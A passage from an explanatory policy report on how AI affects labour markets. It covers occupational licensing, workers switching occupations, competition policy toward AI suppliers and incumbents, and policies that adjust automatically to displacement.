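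Licensing rules slow both the automation of tasks and the replacement of old firms by new ones. If only a licensed adviser may approve an insurance claim, neither an existing insurer nor a new one can hand the whole job to AI. That protects licence holders, and sometimes customers, but it keeps out workers displaced from other occupations. States could make licences easier to transfer while still requiring human approval.

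Making it easier for workers to change occupation would not remove the need for insurance. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates that workers affected by AI recover about 25 percent of their relative wage losses by changing occupation, compared with 20 percent for earlier automation. The share is higher for AI because cognitive skills transfer more easily, but it is still small.

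### Competition policy

Competition policy has more influence on firm turnover than on task automation. If large insurers can keep new ones out, AI will change insurance mainly through what the large firms do with their own staff. Opening the market would lower prices and might create jobs at new firms, but it could also make old firms close sooner. Competition authorities generally try to protect customers rather than particular jobs, so other programs would have to support the workers whose firms close.

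Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, argue for regulatory restraint. They point out that AI already lets small teams enter many markets, even if only a few companies develop the leading models. They oppose forcing those companies to share data or give competitors access, because this could discourage investment and prevent startups from making deals with large firms for computing power and distribution. They also argue that extra data may eventually add little, which would make data a weaker barrier to entry. They want regulators to enforce existing law and reduce differences between state rules, since the costs of complying with many sets of rules are hardest on small firms.

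The evidence that AI lowers the cost of entry is reasonably strong for software and online services. It is weaker for insurance and banking, where a newcomer still needs a licence and customer records. Some access rules, such as those that make banks share customer information, also seem to help entrants. Making a bank share a customer's records at the customer's request probably does less to discourage investment than forcing an AI company to share its model would.

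AI suppliers can also compete with their own customers. A supplier that sells a model to tutoring firms and then offers free tutoring could take their business, and the firms might have few other places to buy a model. Fruits and Stout accept that combining the two businesses sometimes shuts out competitors, but point out that it can also cut costs and spread AI faster. Regulators would therefore need to look at individual cases. Takeovers deserve the same attention, for example when a large insurer buys a promising AI startup before the startup can compete with it.

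### Acting before the answer is known

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a letter in July 2026 saying that institutions "must act now", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The four-sentence letter does not choose between particular policies. GovAI warns that governments that overreact could waste money, while those that prepare too little could leave workers without support.

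Whether governments need to know the route first depends on the policy. A tax on labour savings and subsidies for keeping staff could help workers if existing firms automate gradually, but could backfire if new firms are taking over, so governments have good reason to test these policies on a small scale or limit how long they last. Unemployment insurance, wage insurance that covers job loss whatever the cause, advance notice of layoffs and portable benefits help displaced workers either way. Tawil thinks people who expect very different effects from AI could still agree on better data and on trials of wage insurance and training.

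Governments can also write a response into law before they know how large it will need to be. Unemployment benefits could automatically last longer when unemployment rises, which is when displaced workers lose the most. Help for first-time jobseekers would need a different trigger, such as the employment rate of people in their early twenties, because a sharp fall in junior hiring can leave the national unemployment rate almost unchanged.
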